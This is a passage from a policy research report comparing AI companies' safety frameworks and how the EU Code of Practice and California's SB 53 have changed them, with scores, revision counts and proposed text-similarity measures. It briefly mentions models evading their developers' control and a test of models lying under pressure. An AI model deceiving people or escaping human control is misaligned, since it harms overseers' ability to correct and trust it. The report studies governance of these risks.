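| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
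| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median | | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
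| Best score on each criterion, combined | | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Six frameworks contain all nine common elements, yet their overall scores range from 18% to 34%. A framework can include an element with very little detail. METR counts xAI's framework among the eleven that cover the security of model weights, but Stelling and colleagues gave it 0% for security measures. They did so because xAI states only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", a sentence any company could use.

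Stelling and colleagues got the figure of 54% by combining the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. For example, if one company scores 50% and 0% on two criteria and another scores 0% and 50%, each averages 25%, but a framework with the best of both would score 50%. If all twelve frameworks had been identical, the combined figure would have equalled the median of 18%. The gap of 36 percentage points therefore indicates that the companies made different commitments.

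Combining the highest score on each criterion gives 54%, 20 points more than the best company scored, because the companies are strong in different areas. xAI described five concrete steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, the most detailed account of its kind in any framework, but it scored only 5% for treating risks. Microsoft scored 28% for treating risks and 7% for identifying them. Only G42, a technology company based in the United Arab Emirates, had a formal management committee for AI risk. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers considered leaders in AI capabilities.

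The combined figure probably exaggerates the differences somewhat. It uses the highest of twelve judgements on each criterion, so one generous score raises it, while one harsh score usually has no effect. The scale also has large steps, from 25% to 50% to 75%. Two researchers reviewed all the scores for consistency, and the team published its reasons for each, but this can't remove every doubtful judgement.

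A gap in scores also does not measure site-specific analysis, which here means reasoning about a particular company or model. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security and names its own system for managing encryption keys. Much of that text would be wrong in a rival's framework. G42's promise of a yearly external audit also scored well, but any company could use the same words.

### What the scores leave out

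Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored the presence and detail of commitments, and could not judge how well the processes would work. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. The scores also don't measure whether companies keep their commitments. xAI, for example, had promised in its framework to share test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them.

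The choice of criteria affects the ranking too. Stelling and colleagues put Meta, at 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind, at 20%. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Several of the SaferAI researchers had helped devise the scheme behind their criteria. SaferAI had also contributed to G42's framework, which came third, and the researchers disclosed this. The contribution makes G42's rank less reliable but hardly affects the finding that the twelve frameworks differ.

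The companies' frameworks are an imperfect baseline because Google DeepMind and xAI revised theirs in August and September 2025, after the EU had published its code of practice. Some of the documents are also out of date, since Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development if safety measures were inadequate.

### The same gaps in every framework

The frameworks are most alike in what they leave out. Nine of the twelve scored 0% for committing to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Most start from a fixed list of risks. According to METR, eleven cover biological weapons, ten cover cyberattacks and six cover automated AI research.

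*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo published at Oxford, compared five frameworks with international risk management standards and found the same pattern. The frameworks mostly specify which risks to assess, while the standards describe how an organisation should look for risks, including by considering possible sources, events and effects, and the limits of its own knowledge. Some of the memo's authors also worked at SaferAI, so the two studies are not fully independent.

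The near-zero score for unknown risks is a little harsh in Meta's case. Its framework provides for workshops with outside experts to find new threats, but Stelling and colleagues credited these under the monitoring of released models instead.

A fixed list can be quite narrow. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's framework with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk and found that the framework gave no priority to evaluating 21 of them. Many of these, such as discrimination and environmental harm, fall outside the framework's purpose, which is to address sudden catastrophes. OpenAI also keeps a second list of capabilities that it wants to research. But its first framework included a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk, and Stelling and colleagues did not find such an effort in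 the current one.

The frameworks were also weak on risk tolerance, the greatest risk that a company is willing to accept. A complete statement of tolerance specifies both the severity and the likelihood of the harm. In aviation, for instance, the standard for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is fewer than one per billion flight hours. No AI company stated its tolerance in this form, and none scored above 22% for risk tolerance.

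Despite their uniformly low scores, OpenAI and xAI set very different limits for severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For attacks with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, xAI sets its limit at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That financial figure is less than a hundredth of OpenAI's. Both companies lost marks because neither stated what probability of such harm it would accept.

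These gaps are more likely to reflect missing methods, or companies not adopting existing practices, than copying. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was only 6%, and researchers do not yet know which measures would work. There is also no established way to turn a model's test results into a probability of catastrophe. By contrast, banks and nuclear operators have used governance practices such as risk committees and internal audits for decades. The combined best score for governance was 75%, compared with 39% for analysing risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted the governance practices available to them, whereas the methods for analysing risk may not exist yet.

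The failure to look for unknown risks is harder to excuse because Anthropic's researchers had already described open-ended red teaming in 2022. In this method, people try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model without working through a fixed list. Anthropic's 2025 framework did not commit the company to using it to find new kinds of risk.

### Similar thresholds in different words

None of these studies measured how much wording the frameworks share, but METR quotes the companies' thresholds side by side. On biological weapons, several companies are concerned about much the same kind of person. Anthropic describes someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, OpenAI describes a novice with a basic relevant technical background, and G42 describes an individual with "only introductory biology experience". The companies word this idea differently, whereas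 the Gulf oil companies' plans shared whole passages.

Small differences in wording could lead two thresholds that sound similar to produce opposite decisions. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. Meta's critical threshold applies if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a new model gave a novice the same dangerous help as a rival's model already on sale, it could cross OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Meta's critical one, because the rival's model already enables the attack.

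The number of levels also varies. Amazon has one threshold for each risk, OpenAI has two, and Microsoft has four levels from low to critical. Ziosi and colleagues thought it unclear whether equivalent levels for different risks stood for the same amount of danger, even within one framework. They concluded that the frameworks increasingly share an overall structure but often differ in terms, processes and implementation.

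Some similarity between the companies' frameworks is reasonable because their general-purpose models have similar abilities and pose similar hazards. How a novice might misuse a model hardly depends on who built it. Other matters depend on the company, such as who can access the model's weights, who can stop a release and what customers use the model for. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell AI, while Google, Microsoft and Meta develop it within much larger businesses, so the same chain of command would not suit them all.

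A framework is also a general policy, and much of the analysis of a particular model belongs in the documents released with that model. A framework can therefore have substance even if it contains little about any one model, whereas a nuclear plant's risk study had to describe that plant's own pumps and pipes.

### How companies borrow from each other

OpenAI acknowledges some of its framework's sources in footnotes. Its procedure uses two internal documents, a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections around it, and OpenAI notes that this "parallels" Anthropic's policy. It also notes that Meta's framework partly informed the criteria OpenAI uses to choose which risks to track. Meta required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI kept this list almost unchanged, but replaced "catastrophic" with "severe"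 and added "measurable".

Coggins and colleagues see these references as evidence that the industry sets its own standards. OpenAI did credit its sources, so readers can check what it borrowed and what it changed.

Borrowing a criterion can change which dangers a company tests for. OpenAI used to track its models' ability to persuade people but left persuasion out of the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, argued that the document's only apparent technical reason was its requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which Meta had proposed first. It objected that persuasion might be irremediable once people had been persuaded not to resist it. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation in its framework, however, so the industry as a whole did not follow Meta's criterion.

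Companies also learn from the same outside bodies. METR worked on Anthropic's framework and then promoted the general approach. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information on risk and safety. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a sample framework in July 2025 for other developers to adopt. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues describe its "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. It mainly covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, which the American frameworks also cover.

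Several frameworks let a company take its rivals' conduct into account. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in its 2025 revision.

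These clauses have a practical justification, since a careful company that stops alone may fall behind a careless one without making anyone safer. But they could also weaken protection across the industry through a form of common-mode failure. If one company lowers its safeguards, the others may do the same without changing their frameworks, so comparing the texts would not reveal the problem.

### What the baseline shows about convergence

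The common structure appeared before most of the companies had written a framework. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, all of which already had capability thresholds, tests, safeguards and conditions for halting work. The Seoul commitments encouraged other companies to adopt this existing structure. Imitation and shared advisers, two of the causes of isomorphism, therefore seem to have been enough to make the frameworks alike in outline without a compulsory template.

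The same influences did much less to make the commitments alike. Companies could see each other's best ideas in public documents, yet most did not adopt them. They may have judged that an idea didn't suit them, or that a firm promise would be hard to keep. They also risked little by leaving something out, because no authority was checking the frameworks against a list.

The voluntary system let companies write varied frameworks, but it also let them publish none. Eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework, and neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba, which had not signed. A rule that made these companies publish dull, similar documents could still be an improvement, much as a standard food-safety pack is better for a small café than no plan.

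The companies' frameworks helped shape the rules in the EU and California, so later comparisons will have to allow for influence in both directions. A framework that matches those rules may have matched them before they were written. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the EU code, but it overlaps with the company's older framework, and OpenAI intends to keep using both.

Stelling and colleagues plan to keep their method fixed, so researchers could track the effect of binding rules. If companies with weak frameworks take up commitments that others already make, the median score should rise while the combined figure stays near 54%. If companies with unusual commitments cut back to what the rules require, the combined figure should fall. A higher median alone would be ambiguous, because companies can also raise their scores by copying detailed passages that have little to do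 with their own models.

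## AI companies' safety frameworks under the EU Code of Practice and SB 53

Two sets of rules now cover AI companies' safety frameworks, which the companies used to write largely as they liked. The EU released its Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Since then, six companies have revised their frameworks and OpenAI has written an additional one. These documents can show the rules' first effects on individual frameworks, but there are too few to measure an average effect.

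### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission describes the Code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it offers less protection than a safe harbour. But a company that ignores it has to work out for itself what the regulator will accept, which gives companies a reason to follow the text closely.

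A company that signs the EU Code of Practice must write a framework describing how it assesses and limits severe risks. It must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one beyond the model's current abilities. It must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier its models have reached so far. The framework must also cover when the company will run quick tests during development, who is responsible for each part of the work, and whether outsiders such as governments influence its decisions.

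The Code lets each company set its own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, but requires it to justify its tiers, its acceptance criteria and the timing of its tests. If a framework contains analysis specific to the company, it is probably in these justifications, since a good reason for testing at a certain point depends on how that company trains its models. The Code requires only a "high-level description" of the company's other processes, and general statements can easily meet that standard.

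Some of the Code's requirements address gaps that SaferAI found in the earlier frameworks. Most of those frameworks did not commit the company to looking for unknown kinds of risk. The Code requires a structured search for risks and open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. It also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may express the estimate as a label such as "moderate". A reader could not tell from such a label what probability of disaster the company accepts.

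Most of the analysis of a particular model belongs in a separate Model Report, which the company sends to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation, and it must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A company could hardly copy these sections from a rival. The frameworks that companies publish are therefore likely to look more generic than the full set of documents they send to the regulator, just as the public sections of banks' living wills look more generic than the full plans.

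SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework. According to the National Law Review, it must describe how the company identifies and assesses catastrophic risks, incorporates industry standards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and governs its own internal use of them. Anthropic welcomed the flexibility the law gives companies in how they carry out their safety measures. METR quotes a clause under which a developer must describe how it "approaches" a subject, which a company can do without committing to a particular result.

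The California law also covers a narrower range of harm. xAI (2025) reproduces the legal definition of a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Companies have to consider large-scale manipulation under the Code, but the California definition includes it only if it takes one of those forms.

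New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Microsoft (2026) cites the New York, California and EU laws together when defining which models its framework covers. A company subject to several laws can save work by writing one framework to satisfy all of them, so companies may produce similar documents even when the laws have different requirements.

### METR's ready-made framework

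Neither the Code nor SB 53 provides an example framework, but METR wrote one, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), in the voice of an imaginary AI developer. METR published an editable version and waived its copyright, so companies may copy the text without permission or credit. An earlier edition, based on a draft of the Code, was also available in French and Chinese.

The November 2025 edition marks whether each passage meets a specific requirement of the Code, meets its general requirement to describe the company's processes, comes from SB 53, or offers example methods and good practice that the rules do not directly require in a framework. These labels help a company check that it has covered everything. They also show a busy company which passages it could probably delete, just as FEMA's comparisons of old and new requirements show American towns the minimum for approval.

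METR left some of the reasoning to the company. For example, the text gives a complete list of occasions for testing a model, including each doubling of effective compute (a measure of the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better methods) and each time new teams get access. The list is followed by the placeholder "[Add justification for chosen trigger points.]" The company is the right party to supply that justification. But a company that starts from this text already has its trigger points and only needs to find a reason for them, which makes a generic justification more likely.

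METR has strengthened its warnings about its example framework. In August 2025, it stated that the example did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. By November it had added, "We do not believe it is state-of-the-art". The Code requires companies to adopt a state-of-the-art framework, so a company that copied the example unchanged would be using one that METR believes falls short of that requirement.

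Much of the wording in METR's example comes from the Code, which makes it difficult to show that any company has reused METR's text. METR and xAI (2026), for instance, both define loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", but xAI credits the Code for its terminology in a footnote, and METR drew mainly on the same chapter of the Code. Similarly, the contents list of OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework includes "Framework assessment", a term that appears in both METR's example and the Code.

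Passages that METR wrote itself would be better evidence of reuse. In one of its editions, a model reaches a cyberattack tier when it has a 50% chance of solving problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. Neither xAI's nor Microsoft's 2026 framework contains this tier or METR's rule about testing after each doubling of effective compute. The two companies therefore do not seem to have taken these passages from METR, though other companies may have.

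### Twelve revisions compared

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced what happened to individual commitments when companies revised their frameworks. The study covers the same twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored. Zhu collected nine related documents and 43 versions of the companies' frameworks, including files that companies replaced without changing the version label. Seven companies had published at least two versions, and from these Zhu chose twelve pairs of consecutive versions to examine in detail.

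The twelve pairs contained 710 commitments, including new ones. The coders looked for each older commitment in the newer version and classified it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, or how firmly it binds the company. Replacing "will" with "may" counted as material, but renumbering a capability level did not.

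Language models did much of the coding. Anthropic's Claude assisted with the first round, following rules that Zhu had written. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 decisions individually and checked a small sample of the rest. Later rounds of checking also used Claude models, whose results on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker closely matched the final ones (about 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). But nobody other than Zhu coded the documents by hand, and related models may make the same mistakes. Anthropic is also one of the companies under study.

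Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share was 78% in the six revisions before SB 53 took effect and 72% in the six since then. This difference is small enough to be due to chance even if every change were independent, and changes that one company makes at the same time in the same revision are not. The difference therefore does not show that the law reduced weakening.

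The table gives Zhu's counts for the six later revisions. The first column of figures includes commitments that companies removed or moved elsewhere.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
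| Microsoft, version 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 117 | 45 | 121 |

Anthropic's revision accounts for almost half of the weakened commitments. Without it, the weakened share after the law would be 60% instead of 72%. The result also depends on whether new commitments count as changes. Zhu excludes them, but if they are included, the weakened share falls from about 58% before the law to 41% after it. Meta's 57 additions explain much of that drop, and without Meta the share after the law is 52%. The six revisions differ too much for an average to show much about the rules' effects, so the individual texts are more informative.

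These figures also don't measure whether the frameworks became more alike. If one company weakens an unusually strict commitment and another strengthens a lax one, the two frameworks converge, but Zhu's method would record one weakening and one strengthening.

### What companies tell readers about their revisions

Zhu mainly asked whether readers could learn about these changes from the companies' own accounts, such as changelogs and announcements. Eight revisions had such an account, and Zhu found that these accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. About half of these were partly disclosed, meaning that the company mentioned the type of commitment that changed, but not what the change was or whether it weakened the commitment.

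Companies did not clearly identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu sees this as consistent with decoupling, since an organisation that wants to look responsible will advertise new commitments more readily than ones it has relaxed. The evidence is not very strong, because the models often gave different answers on whether a change was fully or only partly disclosed, and the gap shrinks to about three percentage points if partial disclosure counts as disclosure.

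Companies can meet the update requirements of both the Code and SB 53 with a general explanation. The Code requires a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, and SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. This would be another template, but a useful one, because completing the list would require comparing the two versions. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of many of its revisions, though not of the large revision that produced version 3.0.

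### xAI and the text of the Code

In its December 2025 framework, xAI set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. In its June 2026 framework, xAI replaced these limits with general "risk acceptance criteria" that incorporate a "margin of security".

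Much of the new text in xAI's safety framework comes from the Code. In the sentence on when xAI will go ahead with a model, 31 of the 32 words match the Code's sentence in the same order. xAI replaced "Signatories" with its own name and left out a cross-reference. Other passages follow the Code almost as closely.

| Subject | The Code | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering background information | Eight examples of methods, starting with web searches | The same eight in the same order |
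| Testing models | Eight examples of methods, starting with question-and-answer sets | The same eight in the same order |
| Monitoring after release | Eleven examples | Four of them, including the brackets around "(anonymous)" and "(serious)" |
| If a risk is unacceptable | The company "will" restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risk | The company "may" limit who can use certain features, add controls or reassess the risk |
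| Risk tiers | Measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached | A reference to tiers, without defining any |

The copied lists contain little information about xAI. The Code offers its eight testing methods as examples, and a company can choose the ones that suit its models and risks. xAI repeats all eight and states that its tests "may include" them, so readers cannot tell which ones it uses.

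The Code's chapter requires a company to take specific steps when a risk is unacceptable. xAI copies the general promise to take appropriate measures before proceeding, but makes the specific steps optional and omits withdrawing or recalling the model. These differences matter more than the copying because they commit xAI to less than the Code requires.

In June, xAI also removed details that were more useful than the numerical limits. The December framework still set out the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that had stood out in SaferAI's review, and the points where xAI would block help. It also named the tests xAI used and the outside experts who had helped. In the June version, xAI still promised to "identify critical steps in major risk scenarios" but no longer listed those steps or named the tests and experts.

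xAI's old limits were lenient, since a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would have passed the honesty test. But anyone with the test results could have checked whether xAI had kept to its limit, and the new criteria are too vague for that. The company had also planned to add more numerical limits, so the new criteria were a change of direction rather than just a correction of one weak number.

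xAI's new framework is better in some ways. It covers harmful manipulation, which the December version had not treated as a separate risk. xAI had previously aimed to stop determined thieves who did not work for a government. It now promises a security goal that includes insiders and state-sponsored attackers, because the Code requires such a goal. In the section on cyberattacks, xAI now acknowledges that frontier models in general can already give attackers meaningful help, but it leaves out December's assessment of its own models, which outside tests had found less capable than a human professional at such attacks.

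xAI's revised framework took effect about a month before EU enforcement was due to begin, which suggests that the Code prompted the revision. The company's reasons for removing so much detail are less clear. It may have moved the thresholds and attack steps into confidential documents for the regulator, or decided that publishing them helped attackers. Zhu found no public explanation for any of xAI's revisions. The Code requires a changelog with every update, but a company could satisfy this by sending it only to the AI Office.

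Still, xAI's revision is the clearest case so far of a framework gaining regulatory wording while losing specific content. Unlike the Gulf oil companies, which shared a contractor's text, xAI took its wording directly from the rules. If other companies do the same, their frameworks will become similar even if none of them copies a competitor.

### Microsoft's annual review

In its first framework, published in February 2025, Microsoft promised to explicitly discuss how to improve the framework every six months. A year later, it changed the interval to at least once every twelve months. Microsoft described this in its changelog as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

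The Code requires a company to assess its framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, and SB 53 requires a review at least once a year. Both allow a company to review its framework twice a year. Microsoft had promised more frequent reviews than the rules require, but cut back to the minimum. The research on American disaster plans lacks this kind of evidence.

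The practical effect may be small. Discussing the framework every six months does not guarantee that anyone improves it, and Microsoft can still meet more often than it promises. Microsoft also kept a commitment to run early-warning tests at least every six months on the models covered. However, AI models change a great deal in a year, so a framework can become outdated between annual reviews.

Microsoft also added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, and its changelog again refers to the new rules. The framework has a table describing four levels of capability for its three older categories, such as cyberattacks, but it has no levels for the two new ones. Instead, Microsoft writes that it is "studying and progressing methods" for dealing with the risk. This passage is almost identical in both sections apart from the name of the risk, though the manipulation section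 adds that customers may not use Microsoft's AI to manipulate people.

The companies seem to have written the headings for these sections before the analysis was ready. This may honestly reflect the state of the research, since few companies know how to measure a model's tendency to escape human control. A heading can still be useful at this stage, because readers can see that the company has accepted responsibility for the risk and can ask about it next year. The rules will have widened Microsoft's analysis if its next revision defines measurable levels, but will have added only boilerplate if the same two paragraphs remain.

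Parts of Microsoft's framework remained specific to the company after the revision. Microsoft still explains which general abilities it treats as early signs of danger, and the older tables differ in substance from other companies' thresholds. The existing analysis survived, and most of the changes made because of the rules were peripheral to it.

### Anthropic's separate compliance document

Anthropic has largely kept the legal requirements out of its main safety policy by writing a separate document for them, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It published the framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law. OpenAI has similarly written a separate document, the Frontier Governance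 Framework.

Zhu found that Anthropic's promise to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update repeats the language of SB 53 almost word for word. The changelog itself goes slightly further than the law. Copying does little harm here, because the deadline is the same for every large developer and rewording it would only create doubt about what the company had promised.

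The changelog suggests that the document's more substantial content comes from Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic changed its threshold for AI that automates research in June and July 2026, and in the July entry it attributes the change to a revision of its main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the legal template had been shaping Anthropic's analysis, revisions to the document would more often have led to changes in the policy.

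Separating the documents can also make it harder to follow changes to a commitment. When Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its main policy in February 2026, it removed a passage describing independent checks on how the company had assessed threats, audits of a sample of its security controls, and tests by well-known experts in breaking into systems. Zhu traced the commitment to a passage in the compliance framework that refers to controls being "regularly tested and independently reviewed" and lists some common methods. The framework's wording is more general, and the announcement of version 3.0 did not mention that the commitment had moved.

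The rest of that revision is poor evidence of a template effect. Of the 86 material changes, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. One of them limited Anthropic's promise to pause development to periods when it has a significant lead over its competitors, which neither the Code nor SB 53 required. In the announcement that Zhu quotes, the company described the revision as a move to "more realistic unilateral commitments", while mapping other risks that it thought the whole industry had to address.

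A legal minimum might have made it easier for the company to relax its voluntary promises, since it could still point to a document that met the law, but there is no direct evidence of this. Competition is a simpler explanation, and competitive pressure would have been just as strong without SB 53.

### Meta's 57 new commitments

Meta's revision is the main counterexample to the idea that companies cut back to the legal minimum. By Zhu's count, Meta added 57 commitments, strengthened 13 and weakened 11 when it replaced its old framework in April 2026. No other company in the study added more than 26 commitments in one revision. Google DeepMind's revision of the same month also strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

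Zhu's method counts additions without measuring their quality. A new commitment describing a demanding test of Meta's own models would count the same as one repeating a sentence from the Code. Meta's earlier framework also lacked a good deal, particularly on governance, where it had scored 15% in SaferAI's ratings, so Meta would have had to add many commitments just to cover the subjects in the Code.

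Meta also loosened one of its most important rules. The old framework prohibited external release of a model that reached the high-risk threshold, unless the company first reduced the risk to moderate and then reconsidered. The new one allows release if there is strong additional evidence that the safeguards will withstand attack. Meta disclosed this in its changelog as a change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Because the new rule also requires more evidence about the safeguards, Zhu recorded it as partly stronger and partly weaker, but counted it among the weakened commitments.

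To judge how the rules affected Meta, a researcher would have to read the 57 additions and sort them into three groups. The first group would contain additions that closely match a clause in the Code or SB 53. The second would contain those that cover a subject in the rules but include details about Meta, such as which of its committees makes a decision. The third would contain those with no counterpart in the rules. A large first group would suggest that Meta was writing to comply, while a large second group would show that a template can lead a company to analyse subjects it had previously ignored.

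### How to test for shared wording

Researchers have described the frameworks' common form, but no one appears to have published a measurement of how much wording they share. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes a "recognisable documentary grammar" in which a concern about a capability is followed by thresholds, tests, safeguards and internal review. The description is reasonable, but the frameworks that companies wrote before the rules already had this structure.

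Zhu's collection would make it fairly easy to measure properly how much wording a framework shares with the Code. It includes a plain-text copy of each document, with its date, source and a digital fingerprint that shows whether the file has changed. One simple measure would be the share of a framework's distinct eight-word sequences that also appear in the Code, or |*F* ∩ *C*| / |*F*|. Here *F* and *C* are the sets of these sequences in the framework and the Code, and the bars mean the number of items in a set.

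For example, xAI's 32-word sentence about proceeding with a model contains 25 eight-word sequences. Only the first includes the company's name, so the other 24 match the Code and the sentence scores 96%. Microsoft's promise of a review every twelve months would probably score zero, because it uses the Code's interval but not its wording. The measure would therefore detect copying but miss other ways companies align their frameworks with the rules.

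A researcher could calculate this share for each company's last framework before July 2025 and its most recent one. A rise would suggest that the company had taken text from the Code. However, the Code's drafters knew the companies' earlier frameworks and could have taken text from them, so the researcher should exclude any sequence that appeared in a company framework before it appeared in the Code.

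The researcher could then compare the companies with each other, using the 21 possible pairs among the six revised frameworks and OpenAI's new document. If the pairs have become more alike, the researcher could remove all sequences that appear in the Code or SB 53 and repeat the calculation. Any remaining increase in similarity would have to come from something else, such as a shared adviser or companies copying one another. Matches with METR's example that appear in neither set of rules would be good evidence that companies had used that example.

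Researchers would need a second calculation to measure the loss of specific content. They could count the numerical limits, named tests and named decision-makers in each version, much as Hope and colleagues counted specific details in companies' annual reports. xAI's June framework would clearly score lower than its December one on that measure. A person would still have to read the passages, because a limit of one lie in two attempts counts as a specific detail but offers little protection.

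Researchers would also need a way to compare each framework with the Code's requirements. They could start with a November 2025 table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which sets passages from company frameworks beside the Code's measures. Updating the table would show which gaps companies have since filled, and whether they did so by adding an analysis or by paraphrasing the requirement.

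The sample will remain small for some time, and five of the twelve companies have published only one version of their framework, so they have no revisions to study. Comparisons should also cover any separate compliance documents. A researcher who compared only Anthropic's main policy with the Code would miss the legal wording in its compliance framework and think that commitments moved there had been deleted. Zhu could obtain only the latest version of that compliance framework because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier ones, so outsiders can no longer check how its text changed in the first months after SB 53 took effect.

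## Shared forecasts, test contractors and auditors in frontier AI

Two AI companies can rely on the same analysis even if their published frameworks have no sentence in common. They may use the same forecast, argue for a model's safety in the same steps, or hire the same firm to test it. A count of shared eight-word sequences would not detect this overlap. A mistake in a shared forecast or test also leaves no trace in the companies' frameworks, whereas the walruses were visible in the text of the Gulf oil-spill plans.

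### Pooled forecasts

The EU's Code of Practice requires each company to forecast its own risk tiers, and the company may take into account forecasts and surveys produced with other providers. On 27 March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, where companies that have signed the Code meet the EU's AI Office, discussed how to make these forecasts. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, one option was to combine companies' estimates into an overall view of the industry.

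A pooled forecast can inform the estimate that the Code requires but can't replace it, because each company has to forecast its own models. Suppose five companies expect to pass a tier in 6, 12, 14, 18 and 36 months. The median of 14 months is useful to a regulator who wants to know when most of the industry will have passed the tier. But if the company that expects to pass it in 6 months adopts the median as its own estimate, its safeguards may be eight months late. Only that company knows how much computing power it has reserved and what its unreleased models can do.

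Pooling estimates works best when forecasters make different mistakes. If five estimates of the same date each have a typical error of 10 months, and the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average's typical error is √(100 × (0.5 + 0.5/5)), or about 7.7 months. Companies that extend the same published trend will tend to make similar errors, and more so if they see the pooled result and move their next estimates towards it. The AI Office could reduce this effect by collecting each company's estimate and reasons before showing it anyone else's.

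A pool of signatories would also leave out some important developers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 28 companies that signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

The taskforce has also discussed clauses that let a company consider its rivals' conduct when setting its own safeguards. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at the July meeting, the AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A pooled forecast could make it harder to keep their use exceptional, because several companies might read the same early date as a sign that a less careful rival was about to overtake them.

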